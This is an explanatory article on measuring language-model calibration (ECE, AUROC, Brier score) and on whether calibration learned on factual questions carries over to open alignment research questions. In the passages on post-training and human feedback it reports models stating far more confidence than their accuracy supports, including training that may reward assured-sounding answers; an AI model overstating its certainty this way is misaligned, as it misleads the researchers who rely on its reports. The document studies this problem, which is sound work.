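# Does calibration on factual questions carry over to open research questions?

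## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. For example, a weather service is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which it forecasts a 60% chance of rain. The same test applies to language models. If a model gives a thousand answers with 80% confidence and about 800 of them are right, it is calibrated at that confidence level.

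Researchers also ask such models questions that nobody has answered. Suppose a model working as a research assistant tells a scientist in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend) that a new training method is "80% likely" to keep working on more capable systems. The scientist has no way to check the claim. The only evidence for trusting the number comes from tests on trivia, examinations and mathematics problems, where the examiner has the answers. Calibration tests have to use questions whose answers can be checked. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, points out that a model cannot work out its own calibration, because comparing its confidence with the right answers requires an outside source for those answers.

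What good results on such tests are worth to the scientist depends on what exactly they measure.

### The measures

Write p for the confidence attached to an answer and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (When a forecaster judges a ready-made claim instead, y is 1 if the claim is true.) Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call a forecaster perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it uses,

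E[y | p = v] = v

Calibration means that, among answers given with confidence v, a share v is correct. This share is an average over a particular distribution of questions, so a claim of calibration always refers to that distribution, even when nobody names it.

Real confidences take many values, and few answers share exactly the same one. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bands, usually ten, and compare mean confidence with accuracy inside each. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps:

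ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of answers and nₘ is the number in band m, so bands with more answers count for more. The best possible value is zero.

Discrimination is a different quality. It concerns only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical level. The common measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and there is a simpler way to compute it than the name suggests. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher confidence. Ties earn half credit, as Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, set out:

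AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs

Random confidence gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every confidence would ruin a model's calibration and leave its AUROC untouched.

The Brier score takes in both qualities at once. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, since every gap is one half. The attraction of the Brier score is that it rewards honesty. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, define a proper scoring rule as one under which a forecaster expects the smallest penalty by reporting the probability it actually holds. If Y is an outcome that equals 1 with probability q, the rule S must satisfy

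E[S(q, Y)] ≤ E[S(p, Y)] for every forecast p

and it is strictly proper if no other forecast does as well as q. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives the expected penalty for saying p when the true probability is q as p² − 2pq + q, which is the same as

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The q(1 − q) term is due to chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The (p − q)² term is the penalty for stating a number other than q, and it is zero only when p = q. Not every sensible-looking rule gives the lowest expected penalty at p = q. For example, if the penalty were the distance |p − y|, a forecaster who believed a claim was 80% likely would expect to lose 0.32 by saying 0.8 but only 0.20 by saying 1, and so would do better by exaggerating.

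### Two calibrated forecasters

In a hypothetical set of ten claims, five are true. Forecaster X assigns a probability of 0.5 to all ten. Forecaster Y assigns 0.8 to five claims, four of which are true, and 0.2 to the other five, one of which is true.

Both are perfectly calibrated, since X's claims come true half the time, as stated, and Y's 80% and 20% claims come true 80% and 20% of the time. X's Brier score is 0.25. Y has eight gaps of 0.2 and two of 0.8 between stated probability and outcome, so its score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. For AUROC, there are 25 pairs of a true and a false claim. X ties on all of them and gets 0.5. Y orders 16 correctly, ties on 8 and reverses 1. Ties count as half, so Y gets (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.8.

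Another forecaster, Z, sorts the claims exactly as Y does but gives a probability of 1 where Y gives 0.8 and 0 where Y gives 0.2.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Y: 0.8 or 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Z: 1 or 0, sorted like Y | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

X equals Y and beats Z on ECE alone, although X does not distinguish between claims and Z does. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) explain this pattern by splitting the Brier score into two parts. The calibration part is the average squared distance between each forecast and how often claims with that forecast turned out true. The refinement part is the variance of outcomes among claims with the same forecast, and it falls as the sorting improves. X has 0 for calibration and 0.25 for refinement, Y has 0 and 0.16, and Z has 0.04 and 0.16. Someone who knew the outcomes could remove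 Z's calibration error by relabelling every 1 as 0.8 and every 0 as 0.2, but no relabelling would improve X.

So a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any single claim. X needed only the base rate, the overall share of true claims. Foster and Hart cite a theorem by Foster and Vohra (1998) showing that even the base rate is unnecessary. A procedure that sees each day's weather after forecasting it can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. *JUCAL* (2026) describes X's approach applied to machine-learning models. Replacing a model's confidence in every answer with its average accuracy brings the ECE to zero but discards the model's information about individual cases.

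Both methods depend on known outcomes, though. X had to get the base rate from past outcomes, and the Foster–Vohra procedure uses observations of the weather. Research questions that nobody has answered provide no such data, so even this uninformative kind of calibration is hard to achieve on them.

The Brier score has its own weakness, because it depends heavily on the questions. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a paper on predicting where models succeed, notes that always stating the base rate q scores q(1 − q). A model that gets 90% of a quiz right and says "90%" every time therefore scores 0.09, which looks far better than Y's 0.16 but involves no discrimination. Even a perfect forecaster's score varies with the questions. In Hoessly's simulations, forecasts equal to the true probabilities scored about 0.167 when those probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and about 0.2 when they clustered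 around one half. It is reasonably safe to compare two models' scores on the same questions, but a difference between a score on trivia and a score on research questions mostly reflects differences between the questions.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against confidence, with one point per confidence band. A point on the diagonal means the two match. A point below it means overconfidence, such as when only 70% of the answers given at 0.9 confidence were right. A point above it means underconfidence. X would appear as a single point at (0.5, 0.5) and Y as two points, at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), all on the diagonal.

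The diagram often omits the number of answers behind each point. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents a tool for drawing such diagrams, warns that two of them can look identical while their calibration errors differ vastly, because the answers are distributed differently across the bands. When a band contains few answers, the position of its point is also largely luck. Suppose a forecaster correctly assigns an 80% probability to each of five independent claims. Three or fewer will still be true in 26% of cases, which puts the point at 60% or lower. The typical error (one standard deviation) in a band at 0.8 is 18 percentage points with five questions, 8 points with 25 and 4 points with 100. A ten-point gap is therefore very weak evidence of miscalibration in a band of 25 questions, but strong evidence in a band of several hundred.

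The noise does not cancel out in the ECE, because the formula takes absolute values. If Y judged ten new claims with truly calibrated probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, five of each, the expected ECE would be about 0.13, not 0. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, uses the term "estimated" calibration error for reasons like this. The estimate also shrinks as the data set grows, most steeply for well-calibrated models, according to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025). A model could therefore have a low ECE on ten thousand trivia questions and a higher one on sixty research questions even if it were equally well calibrated on both.

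The choice of bands also matters. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one season of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bands, and got three drastically different diagrams. Their solution uses an algorithm to choose the bands and draws a "consistency band" around the diagonal to show how far the curve would deviate by chance if the forecaster were calibrated. They note that other researchers have reported similar instability in numerical measures of calibration, even on large data sets. The effect can be small, however. When Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested language models on sets of roughly 700 to 1,200 questions, changing the ECE estimator shifted their comparisons by only 0.005 to 0.027.

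A low ECE can also be misleading when the test is easy. A model that answers 97% of a quiz correctly and claims 100% confidence every time has an ECE of only 0.03, even though it is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model's confidence in an answer can be measured in several ways. Stated confidence is the probability or wording the model gives when asked how sure it is. Sampled confidence is the share of repeated answers that agree in meaning with the answer being assessed. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model's output distribution assigns to the answer itself, or to the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is right.

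The three readings can differ for the same answer, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies the reading. None of them measures correctness directly. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points this out for sampled confidence, since a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

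### Three kinds of question

Everything above needs y, the outcome, and questions differ in whether anyone can supply it.

If a question has a known answer, a model may have seen that answer in its training text. Alignment research has many such questions. For example, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models on trivia to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, then tested the predictions on arithmetic, computer code and story completion. If a newer model is asked whether the predictions stayed calibrated on the new tasks, it may simply remember the paper's finding that they generally did not.

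A question that will resolve has no answer yet, but an event, an experiment or a checked proof will provide one. An example is whether a model released next year will pass that same trivia-to-code test with an ECE below 0.05. No model can have access to the result until someone runs the experiment, so such questions are a better stand-in for real research than trivia is.

An unsettled question is one on which informed people disagree and for which no agreed test exists. Because y is missing, nobody can compute an ECE, an AUROC or a Brier score for a model's confidence on such a question. So even if a training method makes a model honest wherever people can check its answers, they cannot directly test whether it is also honest on unsettled questions. Any trust in the model's confidence there has to rest on an inference from the other kinds of question.

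There are three views on how far calibration on factual questions carries over to open research questions. The first is that calibration is a general ability, so a model that has learned to estimate its own certainty on questions with answers will do so about as well on questions without them. The second is that calibration is specific to a model and a set of questions, so good results on one set don't guarantee good results on another. The third is that calibration carries over only in part, so in a new field a model's confidence may still be higher for its better answers than for its worse ones but no longer match how often those answers are correct.

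## The view that calibration is a general ability

On this view, a model has an internal estimate of its own reliability that works on any subject, and good calibration on trivia is evidence that the estimate exists. Early support came from multiple-choice tests of models that had only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in 2023 found that the probabilities these models gave to the answer letters A to D were close to how often those answers were right. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and because calibration on a letter, which is a single token, is little evidence of calibration on answers written out in sentences.

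The case is stronger today because researchers have proposed an explanation of why ordinary training should produce calibration, and because several groups have trained models to state their confidence more accurately in one subject and seen improvements in others.

### Why pretraining might produce calibration

A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These answers mean the same thing but have different probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore draw 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning. They take the share in the largest group as the model's confidence, which is a form of sampled confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 0.7.

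It isn't obvious why that share should match how often the model is right, since pretraining only teaches it to predict the next token. The explanation starts from the quantity that pretraining reduces, the cross-entropy loss. For each piece of text, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Suppose that on all questions where the largest group holds 70% of the probability, that group is right only 60% of the time. Then there is an easy way to lower the loss. On every such question, scale down the answers in the largest group until they hold 60%, and scale up the others to fill the gap. The average loss per question falls by

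0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.023

A model can make this improvement without learning any new facts. According to this argument, a well-trained base model should already have made it.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Take all questions on which the model has confidence c, and let a be its accuracy on them. Multiply the weight of every answer in the largest group by eᵗ, then rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The expected loss changes by

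ln(1 − c + c·eᵗ) − a·t

At t = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a. If confidence is above accuracy, a small negative t lowers the loss, and if it is below, a small positive t does. If the two are equal, the slope is zero and, because the curve is convex, no value of t helps. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated on a distribution of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind, with t chosen separately for each confidence level, would lower its loss there. They call a model that can't be improved this way "locally loss optimal". They also prove that a model is close to calibrated exactly when it is close to locally optimal.

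The theorem doesn't show that real models have either property. That conclusion depends on two further conjectures, both of which have partial support.

One assumption is that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. This is weaker than assuming that pretraining finds the best possible model, and a related theorem concerns slightly larger networks learning the improvements that small ones can represent. Common practice also makes the assumption plausible, because developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training for accuracy while held-out loss gets worse, which would explain why some classifiers are badly overconfident and the base language models in this study were not.

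The other conjecture is that the adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely it has to change its first token, which requires an estimate of how likely it is to end up at Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available at every point in the answer, a small extra computation is enough to make the adjustment, but they don't prove that training would find it.

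The theory applies only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. The model does not need to know which answer is right, so this condition can be tested without an answer key. The researchers added a small set of trainable weights to base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and trained these weights to produce the model's eventual answers directly from the question. They used school mathematics questions and three styles of answer. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the added weights could learn this task well, and had high calibration error where they could not. The test covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style on one data set, but it directly checks the part of the theory that is most open to doubt.

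Strictly, the theory also requires that questions come from the distribution the model was trained on. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining text is broad enough for a model to behave as though it had trained on trivia and school mathematics too, and that each test set resembles a reasonably large part of that text. To be calibrated on several sets at once, a model must also be able to tell which set a question belongs to. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Questions whose answers appear in no text are an even harder case.

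### Base models pass, post-trained models often fail

The main experiments included more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four data sets, none of them multiple-choice: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions that OpenAI selected because its own models found them hard). Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on all four when they answered immediately, whether in a single word or a full sentence. Size made no visible difference, even below a billion parameters, and accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. This lack of correlation is probably the best single piece of evidence that calibration is a general ability, because it means a small model that gets most of SimpleQA wrong can still have suitably low confidence.

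But hardly anyone uses a base model, and post-trained models were often miscalibrated in the same tests, usually because they were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to see which part of post-training was responsible. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations, both trained with cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated than a third version that had also undergone direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the responses people prefer. The third version was significantly miscalibrated.

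This is consistent with the theory, because the theorem depends on the loss function, and other objectives can harm calibration. Suppose a model's best answer to a question is right with probability 0.6 and its second-best with probability 0.4, and training rewards only correct answers. Giving the two answers in those proportions yields an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while always giving the best answer yields 0.6. The reward therefore pushes sampled confidence towards 100% on a question where accuracy is 60%.

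Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, also broke the calibration, though the researchers tested this only on mathematics. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned first, although they were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples made reasoning errors and reached other answers, so the most common answer's share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct.

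The theory predicts this too. If a model needs several steps to find an answer, it usually can't predict the answer beforehand, so the condition for calibration isn't met. Most problems worth giving to a research assistant need several steps. Pretraining therefore seems to produce calibration across subjects, but under conditions that the assistants people use don't meet. Nakkiran and colleagues also measured only sampled confidence, and leave open whether the probabilities a model states in words behave the same way.

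### Training a model to state its confidence

If post-training spoils calibration, developers can try to put it back by rewarding it. The usual starting point is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In 2025 Damani and colleagues introduced a reward that counts confidence as well as correctness, under the name RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence. The reward is

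z − (c − z)²

which is correctness minus squared confidence error. A right answer at confidence 0.8 earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A wrong answer at 0.8 earns 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. Had the model stated 0.3 instead, the right answer would have earned 0.51 and the wrong one −0.09.

The penalty is the Brier score, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is q, its average reward is then q², so greater accuracy also raises its reward.

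Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive a reward equivalent to RLCR's in a different way. They imagine a user who wants an answer only if the model's confidence is at least t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and declining to answer earns 2t − 1, so answering is worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right is at least t. Averaging this reward over all values of t between 0 and 1 gives 2cz − c², the same formula as RLCR's. They first tried putting t in the prompt and rewarding the model accordingly, but its refusals barely changed with t, and it refused too often even when t was 0. Asking the model for its confidence and applying the threshold afterwards worked much better.

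Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that an answer given with confidence 0 earns a reward of 0 whether it is right or wrong. The incentive to be right is also small on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the best expected reward, compared with 0.10 if only correctness counted. They propose either cutting the confidence penalty to a third of its weight or giving every right answer a reward of at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0.

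A more practical obstacle is that reinforcement learning can only learn from confidences that the model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three current open models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. They also prove that how strongly training pushes each confidence value is proportional to how often the model uses it, so rarely used values hardly change. After RLCR training, a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters was 39.1% less accurate on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

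Their remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model before the reinforcement learning, using artificial confidence targets. Each target is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of the particular answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a target of 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.3, so the average target over the 50 attempts is still 0.6. CalibSFT also balances the training examples so that low targets appear as often as high ones.

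### How far the training carries over

The improvement extends beyond mathematics, as the general view requires. Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on mathematics and then tested it on SimpleQA. Its accuracy was about 6% both before and after training, but its calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of the ECE, fell from 0.821 to 0.459, and its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704. They describe calibration as a transferable "meta-skill" that a model can learn independently of factual knowledge. They say in their abstract that the small model's calibration error is on a par with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Gemini's error was similar, at 0.451, but Grok 4's was clearly lower, at 0.307, and GPT-5's was 0.098.

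*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison by testing several reward schemes under one protocol. Its own scheme asks the model for its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this estimate with the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right, and training compares this with the outcome. All the training problems were mathematical, but the test sets also included GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The results below are for the 30-billion-parameter model and use the confidence stated after the answer where a scheme asks for two.

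| Test set | ECE before training | ECE, rewarding correctness only | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC before → after CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Rewarding correctness alone worsened calibration on every set, while both confidence rewards greatly improved it on every set, including the three unrelated to the training problems. The improvement was nearly complete on GPQA. These results are hard to explain as a habit specific to mathematics.

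A model's calibration can improve greatly on a new subject and still leave it badly overconfident there, as the Brier scores show. On GPQA and TriviaQA, the CALIBER model scored 0.205 and 0.170. Always stating the model's average accuracy would have scored about 0.24 on each, so its confidence carried information about individual answers. On SimpleQA it scored 0.214, much worse than the roughly 0.05 it would have got by always stating the 5% base rate, although nobody knows the base rate on a new subject. The model that Wu and colleagues trained scored 0.341 on SimpleQA, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

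Calibration on the training subject is also a poor predictor of calibration elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets, so that training compared the estimate made before reasoning with the single outcome and the estimate made afterwards with the success rate. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the swap made little difference to the ECE on mathematics (0.024 with the targets swapped and 0.028 without) but raised it on SimpleQA from 0.296 to 0.529. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they took confidence from the critic, a second network that reinforcement learning uses to predict the reward. The critic's calibration error was much lower than that of the model's stated confidence on hard mathematics (0.061 against 0.177) but much higher on SimpleQA (0.665 against 0.459).

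Discrimination doesn't always improve with calibration, either. Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and tested it on eight sets of general questions. CalibSFT fine-tuning alone lowered the average ECE on those sets from 46.94 to 25.49 percentage points, but it also lowered AUROC, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 65.71 to 61.20. The model became less overconfident overall but slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On mathematics, the same fine-tuning improved both measures. Adding RLCR afterwards lowered ECE on the general questions to 18.20 and raised AUROC to 71.31, above its original level. Both results were better than those from RLCR alone (31.17 and 69.38).

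Training on a mixture of subjects seems to help. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on academic multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and trivia together. They measured how often the model's repeated answers agreed, converted that into the accuracy usually found at that level of agreement, and trained the model to state the result. On medical questions, the ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18 and AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75. On legal questions, the ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.63, although the AUROC change was not statistically significant. These improvements are useful but much smaller than those on new questions from the training subjects, where the ECE ended up between 0.04 and 0.08. The exception was TruthfulQA, where the pretraining theory also predicts trouble.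 Its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18 (also not significant), even though AUROC improved.

The result hardest to reconcile with the general view comes from the same experiments. Steyvers and colleagues also showed the model two questions at a time and asked which it was more likely to answer correctly. If a model has one internal estimate of its reliability and training only teaches it to report that estimate, then learning to give a numerical confidence in single answers should also improve its comparisons, and vice versa. Models trained to rate single answers were barely better at comparisons, apart from one clear improvement on medical questions, and models trained on comparisons did not rate single answers any more accurately. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns two distinct routines.

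Training on both tasks together gave better ratings on the medical and legal questions (an ECE of 0.15 on each) than training on ratings alone. They took this to suggest that the two tasks can share some of the underlying estimate. With Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, joint training also improved the ratings but not the comparisons. This matters in practice because scientists ask "which of these two approaches is more likely to work?" at least as often as "how likely is this one to work?"

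Calibration also depends on the tools a model uses. Xuan and colleagues gave a small Qwen2.5 model a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics, and measured its confidence on questions it got wrong, with and without the tools. Reinforcement learning with search raised that confidence from 0.879 to 0.948 on one set of factual questions. Reinforcement learning with code lowered it from 0.968 to 0.868 on a set of competition problems. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, since search returns noisy text that can seem to support a wrong answer, while a failed program is evidence that the answer may be wrong. Adding confidence to the reward for the search agents cut the ECE by up to 68%, with substantial reductions on factual questions from outside the training sets too. An assistant reviewing the literature on an open problem relies heavily on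 search, which made overconfidence worse in these experiments.

All of these tests measure transfer to questions with known answers. MetaMedQA, the medical question set that Steyvers and colleagues used, comes closest to an exception because some of its questions are about fictional cases. But even for those questions, the answer key lists "I don't know" as the correct choice.

Defenders of the general view can reasonably reply that the model never sees the answer key when it states its confidence, so a very obscure trivia question and an open research question may not be so different for it. In both cases it has to detect that it lacks a reliable way to reach the answer, and whether it can do so depends on which cues it has learned to use. Finlay and colleagues suggest that the estimate made before reasoning may pick up cues to domain, format and difficulty from a question's wording, but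 they leave testing this to future work. An obscure name in a trivia question is a good cue that the model will probably be wrong. But a question about whether a training method will still work on more capable systems can be phrased entirely in familiar terms, which would give a model that relies on such cues no basis for lowering its confidence.

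## The view that calibration holds only for a given set of questions

Two arguments support the view that a model can be calibrated on one set of questions and miscalibrated on another. The first is arithmetic and applies to any forecaster. The second is specific to language models and is based on what they learn when their training text contains no right answer.

### Changing the mix of questions

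The arithmetic argument has three premises. Calibration is an average over a distribution of questions, accuracy at a given confidence can differ from one type of question to another, and a new field brings a different mix of types. If all three are true, a model that is calibrated in one field can be miscalibrated in another simply because the mix has changed.

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.8 on every question, and is right on 90% of type A and 50% of type B. On a test with 75% type A, its accuracy is

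0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.80

and it looks perfectly calibrated. On a test with 10% type A, its accuracy is

0.10 · 0.9 + 0.90 · 0.5 = 0.54

and it is overconfident by 26 percentage points. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) has a realistic version, with the capitals of US states as one type and citations for theorems in functional analysis as the other. A model could be underconfident about the capitals, overconfident about the citations and perfectly calibrated on the two together.

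The example also shows what transfer requires. Let aₖ(v) be the accuracy on type k among answers given with confidence v, and let wₖ(v) be the share of those answers that belong to type k. Then

accuracy at confidence v = Σₖ wₖ(v) · aₖ(v)

A new mix changes the weights w but not the accuracies a. A model calibrated on one mix therefore stays calibrated on every other mix if and only if its accuracy at each confidence level is the same for every type. Otherwise, errors in opposite directions may still cancel on a particular new mix, as they did in the 75% test, but they can't be relied on to do so.

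The model doesn't have to be equally accurate on every type of question to be calibrated. If it had stated 0.9 on type A and 0.5 on type B, it would have been calibrated on both tests. It failed because it gave the same confidence to answers that differ in reliability.

Moving to a new field can also change the questions within each type, and then the accuracies shift too. Machine-learning researchers knew of this problem well before large language models. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted pictures. Classifiers that were well calibrated on the original pictures were not always well calibrated on the distorted ones, even after a standard correction fitted to the originals.

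Current models show similar differences between question sets. When *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on answering questions from evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the same model's mean confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, though comparing averages could hide errors that cancel out. Calibration can also vary with the language of the question. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that Llama 3 was calibrated only in English.

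### Checking calibration group by group

An obvious remedy is to check each type separately. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a formal version of this in 2018 under the name multicalibration. Given a list of groups G, it requires

E[y | p = v, question in g] = v for every group g in G and every confidence v

In practice, researchers allow a small error. Groups can overlap, so one question might count as medical, as Spanish and as multiple-choice. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) warns that without requiring calibration within each group, some subgroups can be very badly miscalibrated even when the whole set is perfectly calibrated. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) has the related aim of adjusting a model's confidence separately for each slice of the questions.

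Multicalibration would solve the problem in the example. If the model is calibrated on type A and on type B, it is calibrated on any mix of the two. But *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) makes explicit that the guarantee covers only the groups on the list. Researchers can check a group only if they have sampled answers from it and know which were right. Checking twenty separate groups, with ten confidence bands each and 100 answers per band, would need 20,000 such answers.

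More data of this kind wouldn't help with unsettled questions. A developer could add "alignment questions with published answers" to the list and check the model's calibration there. But "alignment questions that nobody has settled" is a different group, with no known answers to check the model's confidence against. Treating the two groups as one assumes that answers given with the same confidence are equally accurate in both, which is what the developer wants to find out.

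### When the training text holds opinions and no answers

The second argument concerns pretraining. Suppose the training text contains many passages about whether a certain safety method will work on more capable systems, and a share s of them say yes. If the model gives "yes" a probability p when it predicts such a passage, its average loss is

−s · ln p − (1 − s) · ln(1 − p)

The expected training loss is lowest when p, the predicted probability of "yes", equals s, the share of passages that say yes. The loss does not depend on whether the method will work. If 70% of the passages say yes, a perfectly trained predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, so it is calibrated to what people write, not to whether the method works.

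The same is true for the capital of France, but it does no harm there because almost everyone who writes about it knows the answer. The argument that minimising the loss produces calibration therefore supports calibration to the truth only where the text is reliable.

On open questions, a model calibrated to opinion can still be calibrated to the truth, but only if the opinions themselves are calibrated. If 70% of writers favour one answer on each of 100 open questions, such a model reports 0.7 for each of those answers. It is calibrated to the truth if the majority turns out to be right on 70 of the questions, overconfident by 20 points if the majority is right on only 50, and underconfident by 20 points if the majority is right on 90. The result depends on how often the majority of writers is right, and better training on the same text wouldn't change that.

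Post-training doesn't obviously fix this. Rewarding a model for accurate confidence requires a known answer to compare its confidence with. People can rate responses without a known answer, but they can't check whether a response to an open question is correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, note that if users prefer assured answers, training on human feedback may teach a model to express more confidence.

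### Could a model reuse a general signal?

The best reply is that a model may have learned a general signal of its own reliability from questions with answers, such as whether its attempts agree or whether its reasoning reached a result it could check. It can use that signal on any question, so it doesn't have to predict opinions when someone asks how sure it is. The experiments in which training on mathematics improved calibration on trivia support this. A sufficiently good signal would make accuracy at each confidence level the same for every type of question, including types that nobody had sampled.

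For calibration to carry over to open research questions, stated confidence has to depend on reliability and little else. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) asked three models from 2024 (Llama 3, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o) to take on different roles. The models expressed more confidence as an "expert" and less as a "layman", although their accuracy was similar in both roles. We would expect this if stated confidence partly imitates how such people talk.

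In the same study, GPT-4o also answered expert-level science questions in batches of ten and estimated how many it had got right. Its ECE was 32.2 percentage points in physics, 30.6 in chemistry and 21.4 in biology. When it estimated how many it *could* answer and gave its answers separately, the ECE fell to 21.1, 16.1 and 10.0. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging how likely it is to be right. If so, the model has better information about its reliability than its usual confidence statements reflect.

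This information may not be very fine-grained. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. Their accuracy was about 67% on each of the two quarters they rated easiest, 59% on the third and 38% on the hardest. They could pick out the hardest tasks but could hardly distinguish among the rest. A model might well rate an open research question among the hardest, but in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model's mean forecast of success on open conjectures was 62% and it solved 10%.

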